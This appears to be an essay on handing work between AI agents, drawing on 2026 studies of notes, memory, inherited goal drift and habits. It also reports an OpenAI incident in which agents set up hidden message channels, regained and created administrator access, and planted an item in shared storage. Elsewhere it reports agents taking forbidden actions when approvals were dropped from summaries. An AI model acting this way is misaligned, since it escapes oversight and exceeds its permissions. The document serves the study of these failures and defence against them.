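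The argument uses a model with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager runs a site that produces nothing without knowledge specific to that site. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, total output is higher when the managers own their sites, because ownership gives them more reason to acquire it. If the knowledge can move to headquarters, whether manager ownership still produces more depends on how much the two sites gain from coordination.

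Let α be the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could obtain without headquarters, and let λ be the factor by which running both sites together raises that value. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could obtain a fifth of the value without headquarters, central ownership is certain to produce more when running both sites together raises the value by more than 60%. It can also produce more below that threshold.

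The argument is about who should control a business, but it also implies that a successor should lose little when someone has recorded what the predecessor knew. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested something close to this with AI agents in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent might have to work out, for example, what a set of dials and lamps did. A note of the rules, at most 300 characters long, was enough to raise the weakest model's success rate from 0.6% to 95.8%.

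Liu then compared a single agent with a chain of eight agents. The single agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history. Each agent in the chain made one attempt and inherited only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done on its fourth attempt, and for the other two the chain was further behind.

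Changing the agent did not cause this loss, since new agents given the full record of earlier screens and actions did about as well as an agent that had made all the attempts itself. This strongly supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view for AI agents, because the old instance had no useful information that was missing from the record.

Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary. An observation that makes sense only after several attempts looks unimportant after one, so an agent leaves it out, and later agents cannot recover it. Liu let the writer of each summary read the records of all earlier attempts, while keeping the 300-character limit. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models in the ten worlds where each had lost most. Telling the writer to list what it had confirmed and what remained open made little difference.

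When a note by one of those two models contained a wrong rule, the next note often repeated it (60% of the time for one model and 49% for the other) and seldom corrected it (16% and 20%). However, wrong rules were rare, and missing rules were a much bigger problem.

The format of stored memory matters when a different model takes over. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models with downloadable weights read each other's memories of 48 invented histories. When the memories were records in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, it made almost no difference which model had written them. With free-form notes, switching models raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by about 13 in the other.

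This was probably because one model left more out. In an early check, one model's notes kept about 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and the other's kept about 65%. Rewriting inherited notes without the original history never brought a new model to 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. When the researchers kept the original history, the repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. No model can recover a fact that the notes omit, but the exact figures may not apply to most commercial agents, which use far larger models.

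Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument therefore holds up fairly well for an AI agent if the operator keeps the original record, but it is weaker for information that never passed through the agent's software. If a supplier phoned the warehouse manager to say the supplier's factory was about to close, neither the old agent nor its replacement would find that in the record.

### Taking over unfinished work

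The next agent may have a record and still act on it incorrectly. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 739 invented tasks that another model had begun. For example, a customer might have chosen a plan and then moved to another region, or the first agent might already have changed an order's delivery address. The new model had to keep the earlier decisions that still applied, update the facts that had changed and avoid repeating completed work.

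The best model, GPT-5.4, met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks when it received organised notes on the facts, commitments and completed actions. It did so in 57.9% with the full history and 44.7% with only the latest part of the conversation. When it was given the correct current state directly, the figure rose to 85.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the current state from the record.

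Average scores made the models look more reliable than they were. With organised notes, GPT-5.4 scored about 93 out of 100 on average but missed at least one requirement in nearly half the tasks. The researchers selected tasks that could not be done without the history, so an ordinary handover might go better.

Models rarely repeated a completed action when the notes clearly recorded it. In 114 such handovers, they did so twice, both times with an address change. Repeating an address change does no harm, but repeating a payment would, so the payment software should still check for duplicates.

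An agent working from another's notes can treat a required approval as optional even when the notes mention it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied simulated office tasks in which one agent had correctly found that an action needed an approval nobody had given. Another model then wrote a handover note, and a third agent acted on the note without seeing the original rules. In one example, the note called a missing security review "a formality", and the third agent then asked to send the document.

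No agent chose a forbidden action when the notes passed on the original condition directly, but 60.8% did when the notes left the approval for someone else to handle. After several rounds of summarising, 97% of notes no longer presented the approval as binding, and 31.9% of the agents chose a forbidden action.

The researchers then took 64 mostly damaged notes and gave each to two agents, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full condition to the notes cut this to zero. The restored text included an instruction to stop, the missing approval, the person who could give it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. A general reminder to check for authorisation cut the figure to 1.6%, but it didn't correct the notes, so another agent that read them without the reminder could still choose a forbidden action.

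A limit that the payment software enforces, like the shop's £50 cap on refunds, avoids this risk because it does not depend on the notes.

### Does the successor inherit the fault?

The full history is the best record of what happened, but it also contains many examples of the old agent's behaviour. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a new model may copy that behaviour even when instructed to behave differently.

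*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent to maximise profits, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted away from the profit goal. The newer models showed almost no drift when they ran the fund from the beginning for 30 steps.

The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more steps with the instruction to maximise profits still in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting drifted less, but some identified the right goal and still failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

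In a harder test, the agent running the fund had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund through the switch and for ten steps afterwards, then handed it over to the model being tested. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the fund fully into line with the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others followed the instructions when investing new money, but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. The old agent's decisions therefore still shaped the fund, much as Wellesley's debts and alliances limited his successors.

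The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models had to decide the order of patients, nearly all of them recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. Only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course. The researchers ran each investment test ten times and each hospital test five times, so small differences between models mean little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may resist drift better.

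A model can also follow its own past too closely. The researchers ran models for 15 steps with the profit goal, then changed their instructions to favour low emissions but left their history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new goal. An operator who corrects an agent's instructions may therefore also need to clear its context.

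An earlier study of the same simulated fund, the *Technical Report* on goal drift by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), helps to explain this. They tested whether agents drifted because their instructions were far back in a long context. In one test, they replaced the first phase with a long message that repeated a single piece of text. In another, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. Agents drifted more in the second test, which suggests that a pattern in their own earlier replies affected them more than distance from the instructions did.

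Successors can pick up working habits as well as goals. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had models take over sequences of shopping, travel-planning and research tasks. On its own, a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than a smaller one, Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely. The smaller model became more careful when it inherited the larger one's history.

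The larger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks when it inherited the smaller model's full history, and 29.9% when it received summaries of each earlier session. The smaller model did better with the full history, completing 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the larger model's history and 14.7% with summaries. When the researchers compared only histories with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures, successors still did better after a strong model and worse after a weak one.

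Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar reversal in 58,000 attempts to fix real software faults. They switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through each task. The new model always kept the edited files, but they varied how much of the history it received. In the table, 0% means the pair did as well as the weaker model working alone, and 100% means it matched the stronger one.

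| Change of model | Claude, full history | Claude, files only | GPT, full history | GPT, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

For the Claude models, throwing away the files as well worked even better. When the stronger model took over with the full history, the pair solved 69.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.61. When it started again from the original files, it solved 79.2% at a cost of $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned work. Programmers can often start again like this because they keep a copy of the original files, but an agent that has been dealing with other people usually cannot.

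A middle course is to hand the agent's history to another model. According to *AgentBaton* (2026), when a more capable model takes over from a cheaper one, passing the history in a log file generally works at least as well as placing it all in the new model's context, and usually costs much less. When a cheaper model takes over from a more capable one, the better method depends on which model is handing over.

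Liu found no such penalty from passing on the full record, probably because the old and new agents used the same model. Liu's agents also started every attempt afresh, without inheriting half-finished work. Liu's records left out the old agent's reasoning, but this may not have mattered much. When Choi and colleagues removed the reasoning from the smaller Qwen model's history, the larger model's score rose only from 23.7% to 25.3%, so a model seems able to pick up bad habits from actions alone.

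How much history to keep should therefore depend on why the operator is replacing the agent. If the old agent worked well and the operator is switching to a cheaper model, the full history is probably worth passing on. If the old agent behaved badly, it is safer to give the successor verified facts and leave out the long record of the old agent's choices. Most of this evidence concerns skill rather than misconduct, and Menon and colleagues' tests come closest to covering replacement for bad behavior.

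### What earlier agents left behind at OpenAI

Shortly before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the internal service that its agents had taken over. This ended the agents' message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents running that model found a new way to exchange messages through the rebuilt service.

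The model's weights are a likely reason. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, became much more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Stopping the agents or rebuilding the service would not have removed a tendency the model had learned in training.

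The tests may also have encouraged the behaviour. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that started on 7 July faced the same kind of test, so even a model without that training might have looked for help elsewhere. OpenAI's account does not separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

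State also passed between agents running different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access, even though they had not inherited the earlier agents' conversations and their model had been trained differently.

OpenAI therefore had to deal with each layer separately. Ending the runs stopped the agents' current work. In the first hours of 20 July, staff also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They began removing files that agents had placed in another organisation's account, and rebuilt some of the affected systems. OpenAI later moved the research model's saved versions into restricted storage so that researchers could not simply restart it.

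Some of what the agents left behind could have done harm even with no agent running. The agents had replaced a trusted item in shared storage with one of their own, which a later test could have loaded automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any test had loaded it. But a list of running agents would not have shown the danger, so anyone cleaning up after an incident also has to check what the agents changed.

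### Three months of negotiations with suppliers

Suppose the shop has a second agent that buys its stock. The agent has negotiated with twelve suppliers for three months and learned, for example, that one clothing maker offers its best prices in the last week of each quarter. But it has also begun agreeing to longer and longer contracts, and the shop wants to replace it with a different model.

If the new agent started with an empty memory, it wouldn't have the old agent's example to follow, but it also wouldn't know what it owed to whom. The full history would give it the clothing maker's prices, but would also show it three months of the old agent giving way on contract length. The shop can pass on the prices and dates without the old agent's replies, and keep the original emails where the new agent can search them if needed.

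| What the replacement needs | What to check before passing it on |
|---|---|
| Orders, prices and delivery dates | Whether they match the suppliers' confirmations and the shop's accounts |
| Offers still open and their deadlines | Whether the supplier agrees on the terms |
| Promises made to suppliers | Whether the original emails contain any that the agent's notes leave out |
| Approvals still missing | Who can give them, and what the agent must not do until then |
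| Opinions, such as "this supplier is always late" | Whether the delivery records support them |
| Access to email and payments | Whether the old passwords and any scheduled messages or payments have been cancelled |

The outgoing agent should not be the only source for this list, because it may have left out something it had no reason to think important, or repeated its own mistake. A staff member or another model can prepare the list from the emails and accounts and compare it with the outgoing agent's notes. Any difference is worth investigating, because the new agent might otherwise pay a bill twice or miss a deadline.

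The new instructions should also cover existing contracts. In Menon and colleagues' fund, GPT-5-mini consistently stuck to the goal only when its instructions explicitly included the shares it already held. Similarly, a new agent told to "agree to no contract longer than six months" could still renew a two-year contract that its predecessor signed. The shop should tell it which contracts to keep, which to renegotiate and which to refer to a manager.

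Before letting the new agent send anything, staff can ask it which bills are unpaid and which offer expires first, then have it draft replies for a few days and check them. If it made mistakes as often as GPT-5.4 did with organised notes, it would get something wrong with about six of the twelve suppliers. The real figure could be much lower, but letting the new agent commit the shop's money on its first morning would be rash.

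Restoring the old model and its memory from three months ago would not return the shop to where it was then, and the suppliers would still have their copies of the emails. It could make matters worse, because the agent would have no record of the deals made since and might order the same stock again.

Some of the consequences are permanent. If the agent revealed the highest price the shop would pay, the supplier will remember it. A manufacturer the agent turned down may have sold its spare capacity to somebody else. Another may have bought cloth because the agent promised an order, and it bears that cost even if the shop apologises and cancels. Whether the promise legally binds the shop depends on local law and how much authority the shop appeared to give the agent.

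Sometimes the shop should keep a promise that the agent should not have made. Suppose the agent agreed to buy 5,000 shirts at £9 each when the shop could have got them for £8. Honouring the deal would cost an extra £5,000, but cancelling it might cost more if the supplier then ended a discount on everything else. A manager has to decide whether to cancel, and the new agent needs to know the decision before it writes to the supplier. Starting the new agent takes minutes, but going through three months of emails with twelve suppliers could take staff several days.
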